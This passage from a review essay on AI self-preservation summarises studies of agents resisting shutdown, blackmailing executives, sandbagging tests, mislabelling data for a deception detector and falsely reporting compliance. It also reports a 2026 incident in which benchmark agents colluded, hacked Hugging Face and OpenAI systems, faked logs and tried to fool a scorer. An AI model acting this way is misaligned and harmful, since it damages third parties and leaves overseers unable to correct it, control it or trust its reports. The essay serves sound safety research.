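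The two models with the highest rates behaved very differently. Gemini 3.1 Pro acted covertly in 55% of its self-preservation cases and intervened directly to block the outcome in 46%. Claude Haiku 5.5 did either in only a few percent of its cases. It mostly argued and delayed, and in 43% of cases it handed the decision back to the person. Zhang and colleagues count this as delay because the person had delegated the decision, but they accept that it can be reasonable. If none of those cases counted as self-preservation, Claude Haiku 5.5's rate would drop from 61% to about 35%.

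Of the eight conditions, what the agent stood to lose mattered most. Self-preservation blocked the needed step in 24% of episodes when the agent faced deletion, but in only 12% when it faced restriction. The rate fell by 39 percentage points for Claude Haiku 5.5 and hardly changed for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Telling agents that an outside reviewer would receive the full log had no significant effect.

The results also depended on whether the agent had to carry out the step itself. When it did, agents blocked the step in 82% of the cases where they showed self-preservation, often by agreeing and then doing something else. When the step would happen unless the agent interfered, agents showed self-preservation slightly more often but stopped the step in fewer than half of those cases. Developers can therefore make resistance less effective by not relying on the agent to shut itself down.

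These agents showed self-preservation in 69% of episodes when asked to give up access or computing power, a higher rate than for shutdown. Every model did so at least sometimes. This could be more relevant than shutdown to a self-improving program, because its developers may want to remove a tool that an earlier version gave itself.

In 43% of the self-preservation cases, the agent appeared to comply in the conversation but had not taken the step. Usually it promised to take the step but never did, and less often it claimed to have taken it already. In another 13%, the agent used the right tool but altered what it submitted, for instance by leaving important facts out of a report. Developers would miss the first kind if they read only the conversation, and might miss the second if they checked only which tools the agent had used.

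Agents cited their own fate in 37% of self-preservation cases, the task in 30% and other people in 19%. When agents faced restriction instead of deletion, self-preservation cases in which they cited their own fate fell from 10% to 3% of all episodes, while those in which they cited the task stayed at 12%. When the researchers ensured the work could continue without the agent, cases in which agents cited the task fell by half, and cases involving other reasons did not change.

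An agent's stated reason may not be its real one, so Zhang and colleagues also compared scenarios that involved the same decision but differed in who would lose from it.

| The agent's job | Self-preservation in one version | Self-preservation in the other |
|---|---|---|
| Label transcripts used to train a detector of deception | 21% if the detector will monitor the agent | 7% if it will monitor another agent or an employee |
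| Take a short knowledge test | 24% if a high score means replacement and deletion | 5% if the score changes nothing |
| Uninstall itself and delete its memory | 54% if the memory holds a free clinic's only notes | 10% if it holds no such notes |
| Name the services that should survive a cost cut | 51% if the cut would remove the agent | 64% if it would remove an ordinary tool |

In the first two jobs, agents behaved worse when the consequences fell on themselves. They labelled more deceptive transcripts as honest for the detector and gave more deliberately wrong answers on the knowledge test. In the third job, agents seem to have been protecting the clinic. The difference in the fourth job was not statistically significant, and there was no sign that agents protected themselves more than a tool. A single rate of self-preservation therefore mixes cases that developers would want to treat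 differently.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b showed self-preservation in 79 episodes for which its written reasoning was saved. In 35 of them, the reasoning was mainly about the model's own survival, and the model told the person so in only 17.

### Threats of replacement

An earlier study by Aengus Lynch and colleagues (2025) made blackmail the best-known example of self-preservation by an AI system. In the main scenario, as described in Chin's *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026), the researchers gave 16 models an ordinary business task and access to a fictional company's emails. The agent learned from the emails that an executive planned to shut it down that day and was having an affair. Several models threatened to reveal the affair unless the executive cancelled the shutdown. Telling the models not to blackmail anyone reduced the behaviour but did not end it.

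Lynch and colleagues had deliberately closed off less harmful ways for the agent to reach its goal, and they reported no such behaviour in real use. A later experiment, cited in *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter–Möbius Loops?* (Hryszko, 2026), shows how much such alternatives matter. Across ten models, blackmail fell from 38.7% to 1.2% when the agent could take its concerns to an independent channel.

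Hryszko reran the replacement scenario with four models, changing how the standing instructions described the relationship between the AI and the people it worked with but keeping the goals and rules the same. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro coerced people often enough to measure a difference, and its rate of coercion fell from 41.5% to 19%. Hryszko attributes the coercion to training that rewards a model both for pleasing users and for suspecting them. The experiment did not vary the training, so it can't confirm this explanation.

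The figures from Lynch and colleagues that Zhang and colleagues cite also show that Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of runs in which it said it believed the situation was real, and in 6.5% of runs in which it called the situation a test. Lynch and colleagues did not assign these beliefs at random, so the gap does not establish that models behave better when they suspect a test, which could mean that tests understate the danger. The model may have been more likely to notice how contrived the emails were in runs where it was already looking for reasons not to blackmail.

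In SURVAIVAL, suspecting a test did much less to prevent self-preservation. Kimi K3 called the situation a probable test in 95% of the episodes with saved reasoning, but still showed self-preservation in 29%. For Qwen 3.8 27B, the figures were 98% and 48%. When the researchers told agents outright that they were in an evaluation, the rate of self-preservation fell only from 68% to 60%.

Two studies from 2026 seem to conflict on whether a threat to an agent makes it behave worse. Mia Hopman and colleagues looked for scheming, the covert pursuit of a misaligned goal, in fairly realistic settings and usually found little. But under one altered set of standing instructions, Gemini 3 Pro schemed often, and removing a threat of deletion nearly eliminated the behaviour. By contrast, *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) found no clear effect from telling an agent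 that its termination would be permanent.

Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues gave ten models seven office-like tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut that usually broke the rules. In one, the agent had to submit its analyses before the operators removed the virtual machine it was working on. In a second, it could cover a budget shortfall by taking another team's credits. Agents took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%. Two Gemini models accounted for two-thirds of these runs, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took the shortcut.

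Blocking the official procedure had the largest effect, raising the number of shortcuts from 4 to 37 in 210 runs. Agents usually tried the official procedure first. In a follow-up, the Gemini models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 blocked runs. Giving them an approved way to report the problem reduced this to 4 of 18, and a policy reminder worked equally well.

The effect of threatening permanent termination was hard to assess in this experiment because few agents broke the rules while the official route was open. There were 4 shortcuts in 210 runs without the threat and 3 with it. These counts make a large general effect unlikely, but the experiment could easily have missed a small one. The shortcuts also included many actions unrelated to the agent's survival, whereas Hopman and colleagues measured covert scheming.

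The models differed too. Gemini 3.1 Pro was one of the two models that took most of the shortcuts. In SURVAIVAL, it hardly responded to the difference between restriction and deletion, while Claude Haiku 5.5 responded strongly. Both studies' findings could therefore be correct for the agents tested. If so, developers would have to measure the effect of a threat separately for each model they use.

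### Four explanations of the resistance

The simplest explanation is that agents resist shutdown because they are trying to finish a task. This accounts well for the maths experiment, in which models stopped without trouble once they had submitted their answers. It also fits the office tasks, in which agents used a permitted shortcut more often when it helped. Chin reports that Palisade suggests training on maths and coding problems may contribute, because it rewards a correct final answer and so can teach a model to work around obstacles. The same persistence makes an agent useful on long projects.

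Pursuit of the task can't explain all of these results. An agent pursuing only its task should have no reason to resist a replacement that will do the same work equally well. But Hryszko notes that Lynch and colleagues observed blackmail even when the replacement had the same goals. Deliberately failing a knowledge test also doesn't obviously help with any task.

A second, closely related explanation is that the instructions are unclear. When an agent is told both to finish a task and to accept a shutdown, it may be unclear which order takes priority. Google DeepMind's results strongly support this explanation for the models it tested. The explanation works less well for Grok 4, which usually resisted even when told to comply at the expense of its task, and for agents that confirmed a genuine order to stop and then continued.

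A third possibility is that agents imitate what people have written about AI. Language models first learn to predict large amounts of human text, a stage called pretraining, and this text includes many stories about machines that refuse to be switched off. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether such text matters by pretraining small models on different amounts of it. Adding documents about misaligned AI made the models behave worse, while adding documents about well-behaved AI cut their rate of misaligned behaviour from 45% to 9%. Later training weakened these effects but did not remove them.

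The experiment shows that writing about AI can affect how a model behaves, but not how much such writing contributes to shutdown resistance in large commercial models. Zhang and colleagues found that self-preservation blocked the needed step less often when they exaggerated the consequences into a disaster than when they described them plainly. If agents were simply acting out a familiar story, one would expect more resistance in the more dramatic situation.

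Finally, training may have given some models a preference for continuing to operate. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) cites an early sign of this from 2023, when Ethan Perez and colleagues found that models expressed a stronger wish to avoid shutdown after more training on human ratings of their answers. That result came from questionnaires, and a model's answers may not match its behavior.

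*Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) reports that developers can deliberately train models to prefer their own continued operation. The researchers trained models on single questions and answers in which the AI treated its continued operation as worth preserving. The models then argued for their own continuation in longer conversations about shutdown and replacement that were not part of the training. In one example, which received a high score of 8 out of 10, the model argued clearly for itself but neither refused nor deceived anyone. These results show that a preference learned in brief chats can carry over to new situations, but not whether ordinary training creates such a preference.

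These explanations can all be true of the same agent, so the best evidence would come from changing one thing at a time. To test whether an agent resists because it is pursuing its task, researchers could offer a replacement that will certainly finish the work just as well. If the agent then stops resisting, it was probably trying to get the task done. To test whether unclear instructions are the cause, they could first ask the agent which order has priority. If it answers correctly but still resists, it has not misunderstood its instructions.

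Imitation and a learned preference are harder to tell apart, because an agent playing a character who wants to survive may act just like one that has acquired that preference. To distinguish them, researchers would have to change the training, for example by pretraining otherwise identical models with and without stories about AI resisting shutdown, then testing them before and after each later stage. Resistance that depended on the stories would point to imitation. If both models resisted only after training on tasks, that training would be the more likely cause.

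### What training changes

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) carried out part of such a programme at Anthropic, investigating why the company's Claude 4 models had blackmailed people in Lynch and colleagues' scenario. They concluded that training after pretraining had probably not taught the behaviour. Nearly all the safety training had consisted of chats without tools, so in an unfamiliar situation the models fell back on what they had learned in pretraining, including how AI behaves in fiction.

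In a related scenario about sabotaging research, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved considerably worse when the AI in the scenario was not called Claude. The researchers suggest that the other names separated the model from the character that its safety training had shaped. They also trained models on stories about AI behaving well. Misbehaviour in the tests fell significantly, although the stories did not involve blackmail or resemble the tests.

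Training on examples of good behaviour alone reduced misbehaviour surprisingly little. The researchers trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 cases very similar to the tests, in which the AI always resisted the temptation to misbehave. The model's average rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included the ethical reasons for the AI's decision, the rate fell to about 3%.

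The researchers got a similar improvement from a different, much smaller dataset in which an AI advises users facing ethical dilemmas. The improvement depended heavily on the quality of the answers. When Claude rewrote each answer as a final step to fit Anthropic's statement of its values, the model misbehaved in about 1% of tests, but without that step it misbehaved in 19%. In a separate experiment, training on fictional stories and documents about those values reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%.

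*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) describes a related method that also substantially reduced such misbehaviour. The method trains a model on documents about its intended values, after pretraining but before the usual alignment training. Two models with identical alignment training could end up with different values if they had first been trained on different documents. This supports the view that what a model learns early affects what it learns from later examples.

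Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the work by Kutasov and colleagues, reports that every Claude model from Haiku 4.5 up to May 2026 avoided blackmail in all runs of the test, whereas Claude Opus 4 had blackmailed in up to 96% of them. Training can therefore remove a specific form of self-preservation. But a perfect score is weaker evidence of good behavior elsewhere if the training cases resembled the test. Kutasov and colleagues had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on such cases, and it still misbehaved in very different situations much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained on them.

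The results from SURVAIVAL fit this caution. Claude Haiku 4.5, also trained on cases like the blackmail test, acted covertly in 15% of its self-preservation cases. The newer Claude Haiku 5.5 did so in 3%, and Claude Opus 5.5 in none. But Claude Haiku 5.5 had one of the highest overall rates of self-preservation because it often objected or delayed. A model family can therefore have a perfect record on blackmail and still often fail to carry out a decision against itself. The comparison can't show what caused the drop in covert action, because these models differ in many ways besides their safety training.

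Kutasov and colleagues also found that their improvements lasted through reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever earns a high score. However, the tasks in that experiment were meant to make the model harmless. The researchers do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to exploit flawed scoring when training rewards it for doing so. A program that updates its own weights to raise a task score could be training itself to exploit such flaws, and its developers would need to repeat the shutdown tests as it changed.

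## Incidents outside tests of self-preservation

Agents have also broken the limits set for them during work unrelated to testing self-preservation. These incidents can reveal behaviour that nobody thought to test for. But their causes are harder to establish, because there is no comparison run in which only one thing differs.

An early case appears in *The AI Scientist* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2024), which describes a Sakana AI system that used language models to devise machine-learning experiments, run them and write papers about the results. When some experiments exceeded their time limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. In another run, it wrote a script that kept relaunching itself until a person intervened.

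Extending the time limit comes close to self-preservation, if that means any behaviour that delays a system's own shutdown, because it would have postponed a stop that the developers had set. But a system could do this without wanting to keep running. Programmers often raise the limit when they get a timeout error, and language models learn from programmers' code. The limit, like the scheduler's call to its safety check, was in code that the system could edit. Enforcing it from outside that code would have solved the problem.

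### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could break into software. In its test, ExploitGym, an agent gets a program with a known flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve a hidden string, the "flag". OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, which were supposed to work separately and without internet access. Most of the agents involved in the incident ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and did not plan to release. About 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, with reduced safeguards.

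OpenAI let two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, study the agents' behaviour. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents found a way to leave messages for one another and sent more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. OpenAI's technical account reports that they ran commands on 41 of the platform's production servers and downloaded four private collections of code.

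The trouble began with tasks that seemed to have no solution. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board.

Within hours the agents had worked out how to compute the flag for any task. But they had read the benchmark's published paper and concluded that the scorer would check the record of their actions and reject any flag obtained by cheating. They hoped to find clues on Hugging Face about how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check. The agents could have passed by submitting their computed flags on the first evening, so the attack did not improve their scores.

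METR had an AI model classify the reasons for joining the attack that 100 agents gave in their written reasoning. Of these agents, 97 were looking for information about the scorer or access to it, 89 for solutions or records of other attempts, and 66 for credentials or shared computing resources. Understanding the scorer was the main reason for about 60 of them. METR did not have time to check the classifications carefully, and it relied on GPT-5.6 Sol for its analysis, which had itself played a small part in the attack.

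Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, and a few refused to take part. METR found only three to six that considered alerting a person, and none of them did.

Agents also targeted OpenAI's own systems. From July 9, some tried to replace the program they were supposed to break into with a version they controlled. They put their version in the storage from which OpenAI's tests fetched such programs, but OpenAI found no evidence that any test ran it. Zhang and colleagues closed the task data in *Hyperagents* partly to prevent this kind of interference. On July 19, agents gained administrator control of a cluster of OpenAI's research computers.

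### Self-preservation, objective hacking or neither

The attack on Hugging Face was mainly an attempt at objective hacking, although it raised no scores. Many agents tried to change the evidence they expected would be checked, as did the version of the Darwin Gödel Machine that stopped writing its markers. At least a fifth of the agents METR examined showed clear interest in altering the records of their actions. METR found faked command results in 96 records, about 7% of the total, and all of the fakes were apparently small trials.

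The agents aimed these tricks at the automated scorer, and METR found little sign that they were trying to deceive people. OpenAI likewise reported "little evidence" of attempts to thwart human reviewers. Reuters journalists Satter and Seetharaman asked OpenAI whether that meant there had been some attempts, but it did not respond.

Some agents volunteered to end their runs early, which is evidence against the idea that the agents were trying to stay in operation. An agent's run ended when it submitted its answer, so it could learn nothing from how the scorer treated that answer. Other agents could learn from it if the agent first left behind a script that would report on the scorer. Agents therefore recruited volunteers to submit early, mostly among those that had little computing budget left or thought they had already spoiled their chances. One agent hesitated because it still had a very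 large budget, but after others urged it to go ahead, it concluded that the sacrifice was rational.

The agent that had proposed these scripts instead deleted its own minutes before submitting, because it estimated that the risk to its task outweighed the likely benefit. Both decisions fit Bostrom's account of self-preservation as an instrumental goal. An agent has less reason to keep itself running if it expects to fail whatever it does than if it expects to pass. His account doesn't explain why agents took risks to help others that had different tasks. OpenAI had trained the research model to collaborate, which may be part of the reason.

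The agents did preserve their work. The one that started the main message board passed its notes to a newcomer that had the same task and a larger budget. Others stored notes on the board so that the notes would survive a machine reset. On July 19, agents running on a different unreleased model found key material that earlier agents had left in storage and used it to regain administrator access. OpenAI's staff later removed 22 administrator accounts that its models had created. Stopping individual agents would not have removed these accounts or the stored keys. Developers of a self-improving program could face the same problem if a version accepted its own replacement but left its successor a way around the developers' controls.

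A broad definition of self-preservation also covers escaping a restriction, and the agents clearly did that. On July 5 and 6, OpenAI took an earlier message board offline and blocked routes that agents had exploited. By July 8, newly launched agents had found another way to communicate and reach the internet. But they were looking for help with their tasks, and neither METR nor OpenAI describes an attempt to prevent a shutdown. Many agents stopped at the same moment early on July 12, probably because an outside process ended their runs. They seem to have had no warning, so this is weak evidence about whether they would have resisted.

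In the online discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior*, one of the investigators said they had not examined what agents did as their runs ended. Those final steps would be an obvious place to look for resistance to being stopped.

Resource acquisition fits the incident better than the other instrumental goals on Bostrom's list. According to OpenAI, some agents stopped reasoning about their own tasks and began to collect access, information and credentials that might be useful to the group. Agents with different tasks therefore pursued the same intermediate aims, much as the instrumental convergence thesis predicts. However, the thesis is about agents with very different final goals, while these agents were all trying to pass the same kind of test and nearly all ran on the same model.

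The incident does not fit goal preservation well, because OpenAI lists agents' readiness to adopt one another's goals among the causes. One agent paused because it recognised that running code on Hugging Face's systems would be unauthorised. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent continued. Omohundro's chess robot would have had a reason to protect its goal from such influence.

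### What training had rewarded

During the incident, the agents planned ways around obstacles. Selection during training may have helped produce the habits they brought to it. When OpenAI reviewed the research model's training, it found a task in which an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. The agent broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a high reward, which made similar behaviour more likely.

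Over one training run that contributed to the model, agents increasingly probed systems outside their tasks, and serious cases of unauthorised communication became more common. OpenAI thinks rewarding such behaviour in training may have contributed to the July incident. To measure the effect, researchers would have to train a similar model without those rewards and give it the same tasks.

Reward strengthened these habits much as the job count favoured the scheduler without its safety check. Tasks that rewarded the result without penalising the method were enough to produce an agent that breaks into other systems, even if nobody wanted one. Some of the tasks were faulty or impossible to solve as intended.

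People also missed chances to intervene, and oversight failed in this case largely because OpenAI didn't use the abilities it had. In late May an OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On June 27, staff traced suspicious network activity to agents in an ExploitGym run, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. OpenAI has monitors that read agents' reasoning, but it was not running them on these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

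### How far AI development is already a self-improving loop

AI companies now use models to build other models. According to LifeArchitect.ai (2026), OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had autonomously post-trained another model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Post-training is the stage after pretraining that shapes much of a model's behaviour. Sol also scored about 58% on OpenAI's index of recursive self-improvement, 16.2 percentage points more than GPT-5.5. The index covers real AI research work such as debugging, but the score does not measure the share of OpenAI's research that Sol does.

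A model that took part in objective hacking has therefore also shaped another model's behaviour. This does not show that Luna acquired the same tendency, but a developer who lets one model train another has reason to test the second for the first one's faults. The research model could also have influenced later systems indirectly, for example by generating training data. METR's agreement with OpenAI did not allow it to investigate this.

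OpenAI's *AI policy window* quotes the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as saying that rapid progress in machine intelligence, including the potential for recursive self-improvement, calls for "extreme caution".

Whether AI development counts as a self-improving program depends on where one draws the program's boundary. Within a training run, rewards determine which behaviour becomes stronger, and nobody reads every attempt. Between runs, people still decide which models to train further, release or withdraw. After the July incident, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model and models derived from it. It also left its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it tested smaller ones. OpenAI's account of the response describes no attempt by the agents to prevent these measures.

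According to OpenAI, staff had reported by July 23 that they had shut down all work involving this family of research models. They later found another version still in light use and shut it down on July 29. A company that keeps many versions of a model therefore needs a record of where each one is running.

People may still make these decisions but rely on models for the information behind them. METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI and used about $400,000 worth of computing to analyse some 1,300 very long records. GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading. METR found that the model often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was assessing, and one of its summaries failed to make clear that an agent had acted maliciously. OpenAI's staff must now normally pause an activity if they cannot rule out a severe alert within 30 minutes, and the company eventually wants models to be shut down fully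 automatically in severe cases.

### What incident reports can establish

A well-documented incident shows that a behaviour can occur, and sometimes under what conditions, but rarely how often. More than 90% of the 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours joined the attack on Hugging Face. But OpenAI has not published exactly how many agents it launched. If there were 20,000, the 700 attackers were 3.5% of them, and if there were 90,000, they were 0.8%. None of these figures applies to ordinary use. OpenAI found that adding the instructions and software that surround its public products could reduce the tendency to break into outside systems during ExploitGym tests more than a hundredfold.

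Comparisons between companies have the same problem. During a cybersecurity evaluation that began on July 25, the UK's AI Security Institute identified 19 events in which agents may have gone beyond the scope of the test. Two involved GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest involved another laboratory's models, according to OpenAI. Without the number of runs for each model, we can't tell from these counts which company's models were more likely to break the rules.

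Explanations can also change as investigators see more data. iTnews' *Paranoid OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face to hide benchmark cheating* contrasts OpenAI's first account, that the agents were trying to steal solutions, with the August finding that they were mostly trying to get their cheating past the scorer. Even the later explanation depends heavily on the agents' written reasoning, which may leave out some of what influenced them.

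The public record also depends on what each company discloses. Hugging Face announced the attack in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on July 16, before anyone had connected it to OpenAI. OpenAI made the connection four days later, partly because both companies had found the same stolen credentials. If the agents had broken only into OpenAI's own systems, the public might have had to rely entirely on OpenAI to report it.

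OpenAI set the scope of METR's investigation, which excluded the events of July 19 and the question of how the behaviour arose in training. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published report. Critics in the online discussion argued that these terms made the investigation less than independent, and that METR should have had access to the research model. METR says any important omissions are marked in the text. It also acknowledges that concern about discouraging companies from inviting investigators influenced how it edited the report, but it stands by its conclusions.

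In late July, shortly before agreeing to investigate the attack, METR urged companies to log such incidents systematically and let outsiders investigate the most serious ones, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Logs would make it easier to estimate how often incidents happen if they also recorded how many agents ran without one. Until companies keep comparable logs, a company that monitors its agents closely and publishes what it finds may look more dangerous than one that does neither.
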